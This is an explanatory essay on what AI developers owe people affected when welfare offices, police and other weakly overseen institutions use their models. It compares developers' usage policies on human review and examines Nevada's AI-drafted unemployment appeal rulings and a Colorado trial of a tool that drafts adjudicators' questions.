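# The responsibility of AI developers when poorly overseen institutions deploy their models

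## Who stands between a model developer and the person affected?

Companies such as OpenAI, Google and Anthropic train large AI models and sell access to them. Welfare offices, police forces, hospitals and private firms buy that access, often as part of another company's product, and use the output to make decisions about people. Some of these institutions have no staff who could test such a system, and others answer to no court, regulator or auditor able to catch a mistake. The debate about developer responsibility concerns what the company that trained the model owes to the people affected by such institutions' decisions.

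Suppose a welfare office uses a language model to read claimants' files and draft decisions. One claimant's payslip covers two months, but the model treats the total as one month's pay, and the draft puts the claimant over the income limit. A caseworker with a long queue signs it, and the benefit stops. Four parties could have prevented this, and each could argue, with some justification, that another was better placed to do so. The model's developer could have discovered that it misreads such payslips. The firm that built the casework product could have added a rule comparing the figure with the previous month's. The office could have tested the system on a few hundred old files before relying on it, and the caseworker could have opened the payslip.

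### From the developer to the claimant

The developer is the company that trains the model and decides who may use it. It chooses the training data, decides which requests the model should refuse, and writes the usage policy, the contractual rules on what customers may do with the model. It can retrain the model if it finds a fault. But it does not see how the welfare office uses the model. Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026) write in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* that developers know their models' limitations and common failures, "but do not know how those models will actually be used".

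Many customers never deal with the developer. They reach the model through a cloud host, a company such as Microsoft, Google or Amazon that runs it on its own servers and bills the customer. The host decides which models to offer and can close a customer's account. It can measure traffic, but it cannot tell from those figures that a payslip was wrong. Google and Amazon also train their own models, so one company may be both developer and host.

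The integrator builds the model into something a caseworker can use. It picks the model, connects it to the case files, designs the screen and writes standing instructions that go to the model with every request. Integrators are often smaller and less technically able than developers, as Reed and colleagues point out, yet they customise the model for the setting in which harm occurs. Several integrators may work on one product. Each can add instructions that change the model's behaviour without seeing what the others have added, according to *Position is Power* (2025). For *Disclosure or Marketing?* (2026), Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues interviewed companies that sell AI products to American local governments. Those building on models such as GPT-4 often said they could not answer an agency's questions about training data because the developer had never given them the information.

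The deploying institution, here the welfare office, uses the model in its own work and acts on the output. (EU law calls the developer the "provider" and the institution the "deployer".) The office decides whether to use a model at all, for which decisions, and who checks the drafts. It sees the files and hears the complaints, and it can go back to paper immediately if it has to. It also carries out human review, in which a person who can change the model's output checks it before it takes effect. The caseworker in the example had that power and did not use it. Reed and colleagues see a clear risk that reviewers will eventually approve what the system suggests without exercising independent judgment, and they hold the institution responsible for preventing this through training and procedure. Companies further up the chain may be counting on it to do so. When asked about biased output, one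 seller in Kuehnert and colleagues' sample wrote that it managed the problem by "a mandatory human review process", a phrase that doesn't specify who does the reviewing or how long they get for each case.

The affected person, who may be a claimant, patient, suspect or job applicant, is at the end of the chain. The letter a claimant receives may not mention a model, and even someone who knows about the model will struggle to challenge its output. Job applicants can file complaints and contest decisions but cannot access the details of how a system scored them, according to *How Supply Chain Dependencies Complicate Bias Measurement and Accountability Attribution* (2026).

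Each party in the chain knows something that would have helped, but none knows enough. Cobbe, Veale and Singh (2023), in *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains*, call the limit on each party's view the "accountability horizon". A company can generally identify the parties it deals with directly and perhaps those one step further along, but few others. This is a problem for any scheme that asks one organisation to assess the risks, because a proper assessment must cover both how the developer made the model and how the institution uses it. Some faults also belong to no single party. Suppose the casework product shrinks scanned documents to save money, and the model, given a blurred payslip, fills in a plausible pay period. The model might pass the developer's tests and the scanner might pass the integrator's, so the error would appear only when the office used the two together.

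Interviews with engineers by Widder and Nafus, summarised in *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026), suggest that people who build AI from separate components accept responsibility for the parts they control directly and may overlook harm elsewhere. The usual proposed remedy is for developers and their customers to share information. *Ensure Accountability Across the AI Lifecycle and Value Chain* (2024), from the US government's telecommunications agency, NTIA, describes developers telling customers what uses they intended and customers reporting back on what actually happened. Brown (2023), in *Allocating accountability in AI supply chains*, adds that an institution that spots a fault needs a way to report it to whichever supplier can fix it. In the payslip case, nothing guarantees that the claimant's complaint gets past the front desk.

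A developer that learns of harm also needs leverage, meaning the ability to change the conduct of the customer causing it. Cobbe and colleagues trace power in these chains to unequal dependence, since a big provider needs any one customer only a little, while the customer may have built its daily work around the service. Providers can therefore offer most customers a standard take-it-or-leave-it contract and reserve the right to change or withdraw the service at will. A small welfare office would probably heed a developer's threat to cut it off, but a national government might not if it could sign with a rival next month.

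### Three ways to reach a model

How much of this power a developer keeps depends a good deal on how the institution gets the model.

An institution or its integrator can connect directly to the developer's servers through an application programming interface (API), which lets one program send requests to another. The model itself stays under the developer's control. Researchers call this "structured access", and *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) explains that it lets the developer enforce its usage policy, monitor use and revoke access. The developer can also repair a fault for every customer at once. But it still has a limited view of what customers are doing, as Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*. A request to summarise a payslip looks much the same whether it comes from a mortgage broker or a benefits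 office. Central control also has a drawback for customers, because providers update their models regularly, as Cobbe and colleagues note, and an office that tested last spring's version may not have the notice or staff to test its replacement.

When a developer supplies its model through a cloud host, the host runs the servers, deals with the customer, and can control the developer's access to the market. The developer still decides whether to supply the host and can still improve the model, but its contract with the host determines how much it can see of a particular welfare office's use and whether it can suspend that office alone. Having a second company involved could help the claimant, because the host could step in, or hurt them, because the host could assume the developer is already watching.

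With an open-weight model, the developer publishes the weights, the numbers that training produced, and anyone can download and run them. Tse and colleagues, whose framework comes from the Chinese developer Z.AI and the safety organisation Concordia AI, acknowledge that the developer can then no longer observe use, trace misuse to its source or take the model back. They add that corrections reach only those who choose to install them, and that further training, even on harmless data, can weaken the safeguards the developer built in. The licence terms still formally apply, but *Beyond the Binary* (2026) cites the alleged military use of Meta's open-weight models, which Meta's licence prohibited, as evidence that such terms achieve little once the files are public.

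Institutions still have good reasons to want open weights. Claimants' files can stay on the office's own machines, and nobody changes the model without the office's consent. But the adopter becomes responsible for deploying and maintaining the model, as *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) observes. That suits a ministry with a strong engineering team, but an office without one would be taking over the developer's safety work with no one to do it. Such an office may well pay a host or an integrator to run the model, since the largest models need substantial computing power. That company then holds the controls that the developer gave up.

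### Two kinds of low oversight

The phrase "low-oversight institution" covers two problems. One is weak capacity, where the institution has no technical staff, no test data and nobody who knows how to audit a system. The other is weak accountability. Cobbe and colleagues describe accountability as an arrangement in which an organisation must explain itself to a forum that can weigh the explanation and impose consequences. Courts, regulators and appeals tribunals can be such forums. A free press cannot impose a penalty but can make one more likely. Where these are missing or too compliant to challenge an institution, it can be wrong for years with few consequences.

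Public institutions in rich countries commonly lack the capacity to assess the AI they buy. For *Legacy Procurement Practices Shape How U.S. Cities Govern AI*, Johnson, Silva and colleagues (2024) interviewed 19 employees in seven American cities about how they buy AI. Five of the cities could not build AI tools themselves. Staff who had learned to ask sellers for performance figures did not know how to judge them. "How do we know if [what is reported] is good?" asked one privacy specialist. Sellers often refused basic requests, and one city that had trouble reaching its supplier discovered that its contract entitled it to five support calls. The sample leaned towards large cities, so the typical town probably has fewer resources.

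Disclosure forms do not make up for weak oversight. Kuehnert and colleagues examined 39 forms that companies had completed for the GovAI Coalition, a network of American public bodies trying to buy AI more carefully. Twenty-one of the forms gave no performance results. None of the evaluations that companies did report used a publicly available dataset, which makes the results hard to interpret or compare.

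Yet these same cities face elections, lawsuits and public-records requests. The records requests keep a city answerable to its residents, but they also leave it knowing less about what it has bought. Sellers told Kuehnert and colleagues that they withheld technical detail from agencies because a competitor might obtain anything they put in writing.

In the reverse case, an interior ministry may employ excellent engineers, test its systems thoroughly and answer to no independent judge. Engin, Gordon and colleagues (2026), in *Governing Well in the Algorithmic Age*, draw a related distinction between a state's ability to govern with digital systems and its legitimacy in doing so. They call ability without legitimacy "authoritarian efficiency" and legitimacy without ability "institutional impotence". Legitimacy is a wider idea than accountability, but an institution can likewise lack either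 ability or accountability without lacking the other. The difference matters to a developer because free testing tools and better documentation would help the American city somewhat, but might only make the ministry more effective at whatever it was already doing.

Most real institutions fall somewhere in between. A technical unit in the British government builds its own AI tools, including Consult, which sorts responses to public consultations and has run on OpenAI's GPT-4o. Privacy International's *From Big Oil to Big Algorithm* complains that the public still cannot tell how the models behind such tools store and process people's data. This is partial opacity in an accountable state, because Britain has courts and a press that can pursue the matter. Elsewhere, opacity and weak accountability occur together. Engin and colleagues describe states in the Global South that depend on infrastructure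 they do not control and whose regulators are outmatched by the companies they are supposed to supervise.

Private firms can also be poorly overseen. An employer that screens applicants with a model may have no one who can test it for bias. Or it may have a capable data team but no outsider who can ask what that team found. Public-records laws generally do not cover private employers, and a rejected applicant can seldom show that the model caused the rejection.

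### Why a general-purpose model is harder to check

Governments have used software to calculate benefits for decades. Some of it was bad, but it did one job, so an official could test it by listing the rules it was supposed to apply, making up a claimant for each, and checking whether the right figure came out. Governments developed their purchasing routines around products of that kind. Johnson and colleagues found that in their ordinary technology reviews, cities asked about security, ease of use and compatibility with existing systems, and often assumed that the software was "programmed correctly" for its purpose.

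That assumption fails for general-purpose AI, which *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines as models and systems that can perform a wide variety of tasks. The model can read payslips as a by-product of very broad training, not because anyone programmed it to, so there is no list of payslip rules to inspect. The developer tests it on benchmarks, standard sets of tasks used to compare models, but Bengio and colleagues warn that these miss risks that arise in new domains and on unfamiliar tasks, because test conditions differ from real use. Performance is also uneven, so a model that succeeds on a hard task may fail on an easier, related one.

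Public bodies have started to look for evidence closer to their own work. General scores offer only limited evidence that a model suits a particular institution, language or society, according to *From Global Benchmarks to Local Evaluations* (2026), which presents a test framework for German public administration. *Agent Benchmarks Fail Public Sector Requirements* (2026) checks existing tests for AI agents, systems that carry out tasks in several steps, against criteria drawn from research on public administration, and finds that none meets them all. Amsterdam has gone furthest towards doing its own testing. *From Values to Benchmarks* (2026) describes a framework, made for the city and other Dutch public bodies, that compares more than 30 models on quality, bias and efficiency in Dutch and presents the results in a form non-experts can read. This helps an institution choose a model, but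 a benefits office could learn how that model handles two-month payslips only by trying it on the office's own files.

A tool's use can also change after the purchase. A reviewer who approves a general assistant does not know what it will be doing next year, as they would with a program for calculating housing benefit. Some tools never reach a reviewer. Johnson and colleagues found that employees in some cities could get free or cheap AI services without approval, using a government purchasing card for any charge, because risk was judged by price under the purchasing rules. Suppliers also added AI features to software that cities already had under contract, and several employees said they had struggled to switch them off.

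## What do developers' usage policies forbid and require?

Developers tell welfare offices, police forces and hospitals what they may do with a model mainly through their usage policies. They ban some uses outright and allow many others only if a person checks the model's output before anyone acts on it.

A developer has little direct control over whether customers meet that condition, because compliance depends on what they do after the model answers. The developer can train a model to refuse a request for malware, but the model receives the same claimant's file whether or not a caseworker will read its answer.

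### Anthropic

Of the policies in force in December 2026, Anthropic's *Usage Policy* goes into the most detail about decisions on individuals, and it treats policing very differently from benefits. Customers may not use Claude, Anthropic's family of models, to "make or suggest decisions" in law enforcement or criminal justice, such as whether to investigate, arrest, prosecute or sentence someone. Because the ban covers suggestions, it applies even if an officer signs off on the model's advice. Anthropic also bans predictive policing, facial recognition and tracking people without their consent. Police may use Claude for legal research and analysis if the work serves none of the forbidden purposes.

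Anthropic allows a model to make recommendations, on conditions, in eleven "high-risk areas", including public benefits and healthcare access. The public benefits entry covers eligibility and amounts, including suspension and termination. The healthcare access entry covers triage, waiting-list priority and decisions to refuse or stop a treatment. Diagnosis and insurers' coverage decisions have separate entries.

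In all these areas, a qualified person with authority to change the recommendation must "meaningfully review" it before it reaches someone who might rely on it or before the institution acts on it. Anthropic defines a qualified person as someone with the training or experience to evaluate the output in that field, plus a licence where the law requires one. That person remains responsible for the result. The institution must also tell the affected person clearly that AI helped produce the advice or decision. Anthropic does not require it to name Claude or Anthropic, give reasons, or explain how to appeal.

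These requirements do not cover internal drafting, summarising and analysis unless that work produces "the ultimate High-risk AI Recommendation". They also do not cover applying a fixed rule or formula if the model exercises no judgment about the individual. An institution can skip human review where the law permits and the decision is wholly favourable, for instance when it grants or continues a benefit. A reduced amount or an approval with conditions does not count as wholly favourable.

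The exemption for favourable decisions is sensible on the whole. Few people are harmed by getting what they asked for, and checking easy approvals would take up time that reviewers need for refusals. But if a welfare office approves a payment by mistake and later discovers the error, it may ask for the money back, leaving the claimant in debt.

### OpenAI

OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), which took effect on 20 November 2026, forbid customers from using its services for "automation of high-stakes actions in sensitive areas without human review". High-stakes actions include decisions, transactions, submissions and other steps that materially affect a person's rights, safety or access to essential services. OpenAI's examples of sensitive areas include medicine, insurance, essential government services, migration and law enforcement.

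OpenAI's policy does not define "human review" or require an institution to tell the affected person about the model. Unlike Anthropic's policy, it also does not require the reviewer to be a qualified person.

OpenAI requires customers to get its approval before using a model for any law enforcement purpose, whereas Anthropic by default bans using its models for law enforcement decisions or suggestions. OpenAI also forbids customers to classify people by their social behaviour, personal traits or biometric data, including through social scoring and profiling, or to predict whether someone will commit a crime "based solely on their personal traits or on profiling". The word "solely" leaves the ban on prediction open to wide interpretation, since a police force could argue that it allows a score based on someone's traits and one recorded fact about their conduct.

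### Google, Microsoft and Meta

Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) requires "human supervision" of automated decisions in high-risk domains, such as healthcare and social welfare, if they have a "material detrimental impact" on someone's rights. The word "detrimental" excludes favourable decisions, much as Anthropic's exemption does. Supervision may be a weaker requirement than review, because a manager watching a dashboard could plausibly claim to supervise a thousand decisions without reading any of them. Google has no separate rule for police, though it prohibits tracking or monitoring people without their consent.

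Microsoft sets its rules in a code of conduct for business customers, most recently revised in April 2025. It requires "appropriate human oversight" wherever an application may have a consequential impact on someone's legal or financial position, life opportunities or human rights. This requirement covers benefits and healthcare because of their effects on people, though it names neither. Microsoft also expects customers to test their applications "thoroughly" and "continuously" and to give users a way to report problems. Such testing would have the best chance of catching a misread payslip, but small offices are the customers least likely to manage it.

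Microsoft bans assessing someone's risk of committing a crime based solely on profiling or personality, but lets an AI system support a human assessment that already rests on verifiable facts linked to a crime. It prohibits facial recognition by state and local police in the United States, and bars police everywhere from using real-time facial recognition on mobile cameras to identify people in uncontrolled settings. Government bodies may infer sensitive information about people without their consent only if they do so lawfully, under judicial oversight, and in a jurisdiction with "a fair and independent judiciary". Microsoft does not explain who decides whether a judiciary meets that standard.

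Meta's *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy*, which governs a family of open-weight models, takes another approach. It prohibits "discrimination or other unlawful or harmful conduct" in the provision of economic benefits and essential services, but lets customers decide how to avoid that result and whether to use a reviewer. The policy also forbids unlicensed medical practice. Meta has since begun selling access to models through its own API, under a separate acceptable use policy. According to ConductAtlas, which tracks changes to companies' terms, in August 2026 Meta made API customers responsible for actions resulting from the model's outputs as well as for the outputs themselves.

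| Company | Condition on benefits and health decisions | Main limits on policing |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Meaningful review by a qualified person who can change the output; disclosure to the affected person | No making or suggesting decisions |
| OpenAI | "Human review" of high-stakes actions | OpenAI's approval before use; no crime prediction based solely on traits or profiling |
| Google | "Human supervision" of detrimental automated decisions | No tracking or monitoring without consent |
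| Microsoft | "Appropriate human oversight"; continuous testing | No crime-risk assessment based solely on profiling; bans on some facial recognition |
| Meta (Llama 4) | No discrimination or other unlawful or harmful conduct | No processing of sensitive data without a legal right to it |

### Whose policy binds a cloud customer?

The rules a customer must follow depend largely on which company sells the model. Anthropic itself sells Claude on Amazon's Bedrock service, according to AWS's *Serverless Third-Party Models on Amazon Bedrock*. Customers accept the August 2025 version of Anthropic's commercial terms, which makes the usage policy part of the contract. They must also answer Anthropic's reasonable requests for information, including requests to verify who they are and how they use the model. The usage policy explicitly covers people who use Claude through cloud hosts.

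Microsoft supplies OpenAI's models on Azure, its cloud, under the customer's Azure terms, and looks for signs of breaches of its own code of conduct. A benefits office using a GPT model this way must therefore first meet Microsoft's standard of "appropriate human oversight", rather than OpenAI's standard of "human review". OpenAI requires customers that are police agencies to get approval, but Microsoft's code has no general requirement of this kind.

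Two companies' rules can also apply at once. According to Microsoft's *Summary of Changes* (2026), its terms have stated since June 2026 that the code still applies to models on its platform that Microsoft does not provide or sell. For the Grok models, which it does sell, Microsoft adds the usage policy of their developer, xAI, and gives xAI the right to enforce it. Similarly, according to Meta's *Troubleshooting & FAQ*, Meta's licence and use policy apply to Llama customers, and hosts may add their own terms.

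When an integrator buys the model, the office may never see these documents. Anthropic's policy still applies to the end users of products that include Claude, so a caseworker who approves a draft inside a casework product may have to follow rules that only the integrator has read.

### How the rules have changed

Anthropic's *Usage Policy* (2024), which took effect on 6 June 2024, required review of "decisions made about an individual" in high-risk domains. It did not list public benefits among those domains, although the entries on legal decisions and financial eligibility could have covered them.

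On 15 August 2025, Anthropic's *Usage policy update* (2025) announced that from 15 September the high-risk requirements would apply only where a model's outputs were "consumer-facing", and not to dealings between businesses. Anthropic called this a clarification, prompted by the growth in its business customers. If a benefits office used a model to list doubtful claims for its caseworkers, the list might stop someone's income, but it would not be consumer-facing in any ordinary sense. The office could therefore have argued that it owed claimants neither a qualified reviewer nor a notice about AI.

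By December 2026 Anthropic had dropped that limit. The requirements now apply to "anyone who uses our products to make a High-risk AI Recommendation", and they list public benefits separately. A recommendation that only staff see can be covered if the office uses it to carry out a decision about a claimant. The rules still exclude internal drafting and analysis, which preserves some of the old distinction.

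The wording of the police rules has also changed. In 2024 Anthropic barred all official law enforcement uses except back-office work and data analysis to find missing people. It rewrote this passage in 2025 and said the change did not alter what the policy allowed. The current policy has no express exception for finding missing people. A police force that wants to trace a missing teenager through phone records would have to reconcile that with the ban on tracking someone without consent.

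OpenAI has moved from banning some high-risk uses towards setting conditions on them. An older version of its rules, which survives in an unofficial copy titled *Usage policies*, listed "High risk government decision-making" among the disallowed uses. By October 2025, OpenAI's *Usage policies* instead prohibited automating "high-stakes decisions" without human review. The 2026 version replaced "decisions" with "actions" and specified that these include submissions and transactions. The new wording suits AI agents, which can file a form or stop a payment without producing anything an office would record as a decision.

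OpenAI also once required customers to register their applications. According to OpenAI's own record of changes, it dropped that requirement in November 2022 and turned to monitoring for violations.

### Separate terms for governments

Anthropic may sign contracts with "certain governmental customers" that tailor its restrictions to their public mission and legal authorities. To do so, it must judge that the contract's restrictions and the safeguards are together adequate to mitigate the potential harms. The 2024 policy contained the same clause.

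There are decent reasons for such a clause. A policy written for every customer may not suit a health ministry's statutory duties, and tailored terms could be stricter than the standard ones. But Anthropic does not name any restrictions that tailored terms must keep or commit to publishing the contracts, so a claimant who reads the public policy cannot tell whether it applies to the office that stopped the payment. The reference to "legal authorities" also offers little protection in a country whose government defines its own powers and faces no independent court, and Anthropic's view of what is adequate may be the only check left there.

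Other developers allow for similar exceptions. OpenAI grants them case by case after considering the partner, the proposed use, the safeguards and the partner's commitments to comply. Google may make an exception where substantial public benefits outweigh the harms, and Meta invites government agencies to ask about uses of Llama that its policy prohibits.

OpenAI has made part of one such agreement public. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *OpenAI's statement on their agreement with the US Department of War* reproduces language that lets the department use the system for "all lawful purposes", subject to applicable law and established safety and oversight protocols. OpenAI lists three uses it still rules out: mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions such as social credit systems. The last of these is a version of the rule that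 matters most to benefit claimants, and OpenAI kept it even for a customer with far more bargaining power than a welfare office.

### A clerk approves the flags

Suppose a benefits office runs a model over its open claims every night. The model flags some for suspension, and a clerk approves or rejects each flag before any payment stops. Does the office comply with the developer's usage policy?

Whether Anthropic's policy allows the office to use a model to flag suspected fraud depends largely on who receives the flags. If they go to investigators who can prosecute, the model is arguably suggesting a decision to investigate. Anthropic forbids that in law enforcement and criminal justice, even if clerks approve the flags. But the policy doesn't define "law enforcement". A benefits office may have a fraud team whose officers can refer cases to prosecutors but cannot arrest anyone, and it is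 unclear whether the term covers them. The policy does allow some analysis that people have agreed to, such as fraud detection on a financial account. It is also unclear whether claimants agree in that sense when they sign a claim form because they need the benefits to buy food.

If the flags concern only eligibility, the high-risk requirements seem to apply, because Anthropic lists suspension by name. The office might reply that a flag is only internal analysis. That argument depends on the word "ultimate". The exclusion is hard to claim when the screen shows "suspend, income over limit" and the clerk only accepts or rejects, because the model has then made the last recommendation before the decision. The office has a much better case if a flag moves the claim up a queue and an officer then opens the file and reaches an independent recommendation. The model's output could be identical in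 both cases, and an office short of reviewers has an obvious reason to describe its flags as a way of sorting the queue.

The exclusion for fixed rules raises a similar difficulty. Comparing a claimant's income with a limit applies a fixed rule, but in the payslip case the model also had to work out that the total covered two months, and it got that wrong. Reading an ambiguous document looks like judgment about an individual, though an office could describe the whole process as arithmetic.

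If the requirements apply, the clerk needs relevant training or experience and the power to reject a flag, and an ordinary caseworker would probably have both. The word "meaningfully" is harder to apply. A clerk who opens the payslip and checks the dates meets the standard, but one who clears several hundred flags in a shift without opening a file does not. Many clerks would fall somewhere in between, and Anthropic sets no minimum review time, no duty to look at the source document and no check on how often reviewers disagree with the model. The office must also tell the claimant that AI played a part. If local law permits, it can keep paying unflagged claims without any review, since continuing a benefit in full is wholly favourable to the claimant.

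Under OpenAI's policy, suspension materially affects the claimant, and cash benefits very likely count as essential government services. An office would struggle to argue otherwise, because the policy's list of sensitive areas is open-ended. The suspension therefore needs human review. On a literal reading, the office meets this requirement because a human approves every flag. But approving a flag without reading the file is arguably not review at all. OpenAI might well agree, because its principles for national security customers, which also cover police, require that human judgment be "meaningful in practice, not merely formal". The policy that an ordinary benefits office must follow does not include those words.

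Under OpenAI's policy, the data used to produce the flag could matter more than whether a clerk reviews it. Comparing a payslip with an income limit seems acceptable. Scoring claimants on their household, neighbourhood and past behaviour looks like the profiling that OpenAI prohibits, even with human review. If the score predicts benefit fraud, which is a crime, the rule on crime prediction is also relevant. The office might then argue that the prediction also relied on a discrepancy in the file, so it was not based solely on traits or profiling.

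OpenAI does not define "profiling" either. It can hardly mean every automated assessment of someone's finances, because that would ban much ordinary eligibility work, and OpenAI expressly allows automation in government services with human review.

The office complies with Anthropic's policy if a qualified clerk really examines the flags and the letter mentions AI. It probably complies with OpenAI's if a clerk approves the flags and the model hasn't profiled anyone. The notice may be the difference that matters most to claimants, because someone who knows that software read their payslip has a reason to ask a person to read it again.

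Developers could remove some of this uncertainty with little effort by publishing worked examples. In its questions and answers on Llama, Meta considers an imaginary electricity company that wants help managing a city's grid, and concludes that its policy forbids this. A few similar examples about benefits decisions would help an office understand what "review" means more than adding another adjective to the word would.

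### Who should carry the duty?

Critics can fairly object that these rules give the hardest job to the institutions least able to do it. Anthropic's terms on Bedrock, as AWS publishes them, make the customer responsible for judging whether outputs suit its purpose, "including where human review is appropriate". If someone sues Anthropic because a customer broke the usage policy, the customer must defend the claim and pay any judgment, with limited exceptions. In *OpenAI Updates Usage Policies*, the law firm Baker Donelson responded to the October 2025 policy by advising organisations to revise their own policies and ensure proper professional oversight of high-risk uses. A hospital group with lawyers and a compliance department can follow that advice. The American city employees whom Johnson and colleagues interviewed could not tell whether a seller's performance figures were any good. They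 would find the advice much harder to follow, and a rule requiring a qualified reviewer does not help their offices hire one.

A convincing reply is that the institution should make the final check, because only it knows the case. The caseworker can open the file, call the claimant and apply local rules that the developer has never read. A developer that reviewed suspensions would need access to claimants' records and would become a sort of private, unelected benefits tribunal.

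It is a weaker argument for leaving everything else to the office. The clerk knows the claimant, but the developer is better placed to discover that its model tends to misread payslips covering unusual periods, and a clerk who knew this could check those payslips more closely. The developer could also spell out what a meaningful review involves, for example that the reviewer must see the original document and that the office must count how often reviewers overrule the model. OpenAI states in its policy that it publishes what its systems can and cannot do, but a general account of a model's limits is less specific than a warning about payslips. If the duty to review is to stay with the institution, a developer has some reason to ask, before selling to a small welfare office, whether the office can carry it out.

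The reply does least for people governed by a capable ministry that no one holds to account. Such a ministry knows the facts of each case, and it could give every file to a trained official with full authority, tell every claimant about the AI, and still cut off the government's critics. Doing so would probably break another rule, such as OpenAI's ban on interfering with people's human rights, but someone would have to notice and complain before the developer could enforce it.

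Anthropic provides an email address for reporting inaccurate, biased or harmful output, and a claimant whose benefit has stopped could in principle write to it. But Anthropic lets the benefits office leave the developer's name out of the notice, so the claimant may not know which company to contact.

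## What has happened when welfare agencies used these models?

In 2024 Nevada set out to become the first American state to use generative AI to draft rulings on unemployment benefits. Google's policy requires "human supervision" when such decisions go against someone, and Nevada promised a human check from the start. The system is now in use, but neither the state nor Google appears to have published how often its drafts are wrong or how often wrong drafts become rulings.

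### Nevada's unemployment appeals

An unemployed Nevadan who loses a benefits decision can appeal to a referee, a state employee who hears both sides by video, takes evidence and writes a ruling. Appeals piled up during the pandemic, and by 2023 the state's employment department, DETR, had more than 40,000 waiting. DETR began talking to Google that year. In August 2024 the state approved a contract worth about $1 million, according to Gizmodo's *Google's AI Will Help Decide Whether Unemployed Workers Get Benefits*.

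The system runs on Vertex AI, Google's cloud service for building AI applications. The model receives the hearing transcript and the documents, looks up passages in a database of Nevada unemployment law and past appeals, and drafts a ruling. This method, called retrieval-augmented generation, reduces but does not eliminate the risk that the model will invent law. The referee either signs the draft or rewrites it, and DETR investigates any disagreement.

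Google developed the model and hosted it on its cloud platform. It agreed not to use claimants' data for other purposes and accepted an accuracy target. DETR chose the task, tested the drafts on old appeals and decided how referees would check them. It also planned a committee to look for invented facts and bias, which would meet weekly during development and quarterly after launch. When Gizmodo asked about referees trusting the model too much, a Google spokesperson replied that the company helps customers "identify and address any potential bias" and comply with the law. The reply seems to address bias in the model rather than whether referees would keep checking its drafts.

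The state's best-known claim is about speed. In mid-2024 DETR's head of technology, Carl Stanfield, said in The Nevada Independent's *Nevada agencies eye artificial intelligence to speed jobless claims, DMV queries* that a ruling took a referee three hours on average and the model five minutes. In May 2025 Stanfield spoke as if the tool were already in use. Route Fifty's *Nevada turns to AI to speed up unemployment appeals* quoted Stanfield's figures of two minutes for the model and another three to five for the referee, and the state's estimate that the process had become four times faster. Nevada DETR's *Transforming Public Service*, an entry for a government technology award, claimed that the tool had cut turnaround by up to 75 per cent but gave no figure for accuracy.

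But DETR had not launched the tool by March 2026. It planned to do so within weeks, according to The Nevada Independent's *Nevada will use AI for unemployment appeals. Some lawmakers are skeptical*, which AP (2026) carried on 10 March. The 2025 figures therefore probably came from tests or limited use. The tool also can't have done much to clear the backlog, which had fallen below 5,000 by September 2024, months before the state planned to launch the tool.

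By 2026 the agency was also allowing more time for the human check, which a spokesperson told The Nevada Independent could add 10 to 30 minutes. A five-minute ruling would then take 15 to 35 minutes. This would still save a lot of time on a three-hour case, but Stanfield had said a very simple ruling took about 15 minutes by hand, so easy appeals might take as long as before or longer. Morgan Shah of Nevada Legal Services, which represents claimants, told Gizmodo that the agency would save time only if the review was "very cursory". That overstates the problem for long cases, because the referee sat through the hearing and already knows the case. But a hearing can last five hours, and half an hour is not much time to find what a fluent draft has left out.

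Problems with accuracy caused the delay. The contract required the model to make decisions that state workers judged correct 90 per cent of the time. In tests the model sometimes cited the wrong Nevada law and failed to use all the documents in an appeal. DETR's director, Christopher Sewell, said that the agency had fixed both faults but that getting accurate rulings was "taking a lot longer than we thought". By March 2026 the state had spent about $1.1 million of an expected $2.6 million.

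The agency deserves credit for delaying the launch even after telling the press for two years that the tool was nearly ready or already working. It also dropped a separate AI invoice project that fell short of expectations. But the 90 per cent score is hard to interpret without knowing how often two referees would agree on the same appeal. The score would also be too high if the state workers who scored the drafts were inclined to trust them.

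Two state senators objected. Skip Daly doubted the savings and expected referees to become less careful: "You get used to it, and then you get comfortable with it." Dina Neal complained that the state had contracted with Google over claimants' cases without asking the claimants, who cannot opt out. Junggab Son, a computer scientist at the University of Nevada, Las Vegas, reviewed the contract and security documents for The Nevada Independent. He thought Google's platform was secure but shared Daly's worry about misplaced trust. Elizabeth Carmona, a lawyer at Nevada Legal Services, told Gizmodo that a court cannot replace a referee's findings of fact with its own, so an invented fact that the referee misses may stand.

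Little has been reported since the launch. Nevada Current's *Nevada lawmakers propose oversight for state, local agencies using AI* (2026) reported that the tool was in use by September, and Neal said that nobody had reviewed its failures or looked for cases where staff deferred to it. Edgar Flores, who chairs the relevant committee, said lawmakers had heard of people who could not reach a human during an appeal. His account is second-hand, and he gave no numbers. The committee has approved a request for an oversight bill, which the legislature will take up in 2027.

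Google's contract denies it access to personally identifiable information from the hearings. This protects claimants' privacy but makes it difficult for Google to check drafts against the case files. Google could still have made it a condition of the contract that DETR report totals, such as how often referees reject a draft, but news reports mention no such condition. The accuracy target is the only safeguard known to have changed what happened, and it was part of the state's purchase contract, not Google's usage policy.

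### A controlled trial in Colorado

Much better evidence comes from a simpler task. Before deciding an unemployment claim, a Colorado adjudicator often has to send follow-up questions to the worker or the former employer, for instance about an argument that led the worker to quit. *Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration* (Magesh, Martin and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that suggests topics and drafts the questions. The team, mostly from Stanford, built it with the US Department of Labor and Colorado's labour department. Claimants' files had to stay inside the state's secure system, so the team used open-weight models. It fine-tuned a small version of Llama 3 on 46,000 examples from past cases, and Meta, which developed Llama 3, would have seen none of this work.

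Eight adjudicators worked through old claims from people who had quit their jobs, ten a week, using the tool every other week. Each of the 200 claims in the sample went to four adjudicators, two with the tool and two without. The trial produced 788 drafts instead of 800 because one adjudicator was promoted halfway through. Six quality assurance staff and managers then compared pairs of drafts for the same claim, without knowing whether a person, the model or both had written them.

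The tool saved an average of four seconds per draft, a difference that chance could easily explain. The reviewers showed no clear preference for the drafts written with its help. Adjudicators who used it asked slightly more questions, 4.3 on average compared with 3.8, but were no more likely to send any.

Even so, all eight adjudicators called the tool useful, and six said they would use it regularly. Only half believed it saved time, so a mistaken belief about speed doesn't fully explain their approval. The tool quickly confirmed that easy claims needed little work, but adjudicators already handled those quickly. On hard claims, it saved them time that they then spent editing the draft. People may well like having something to start from even when finishing it takes as long as writing their own.

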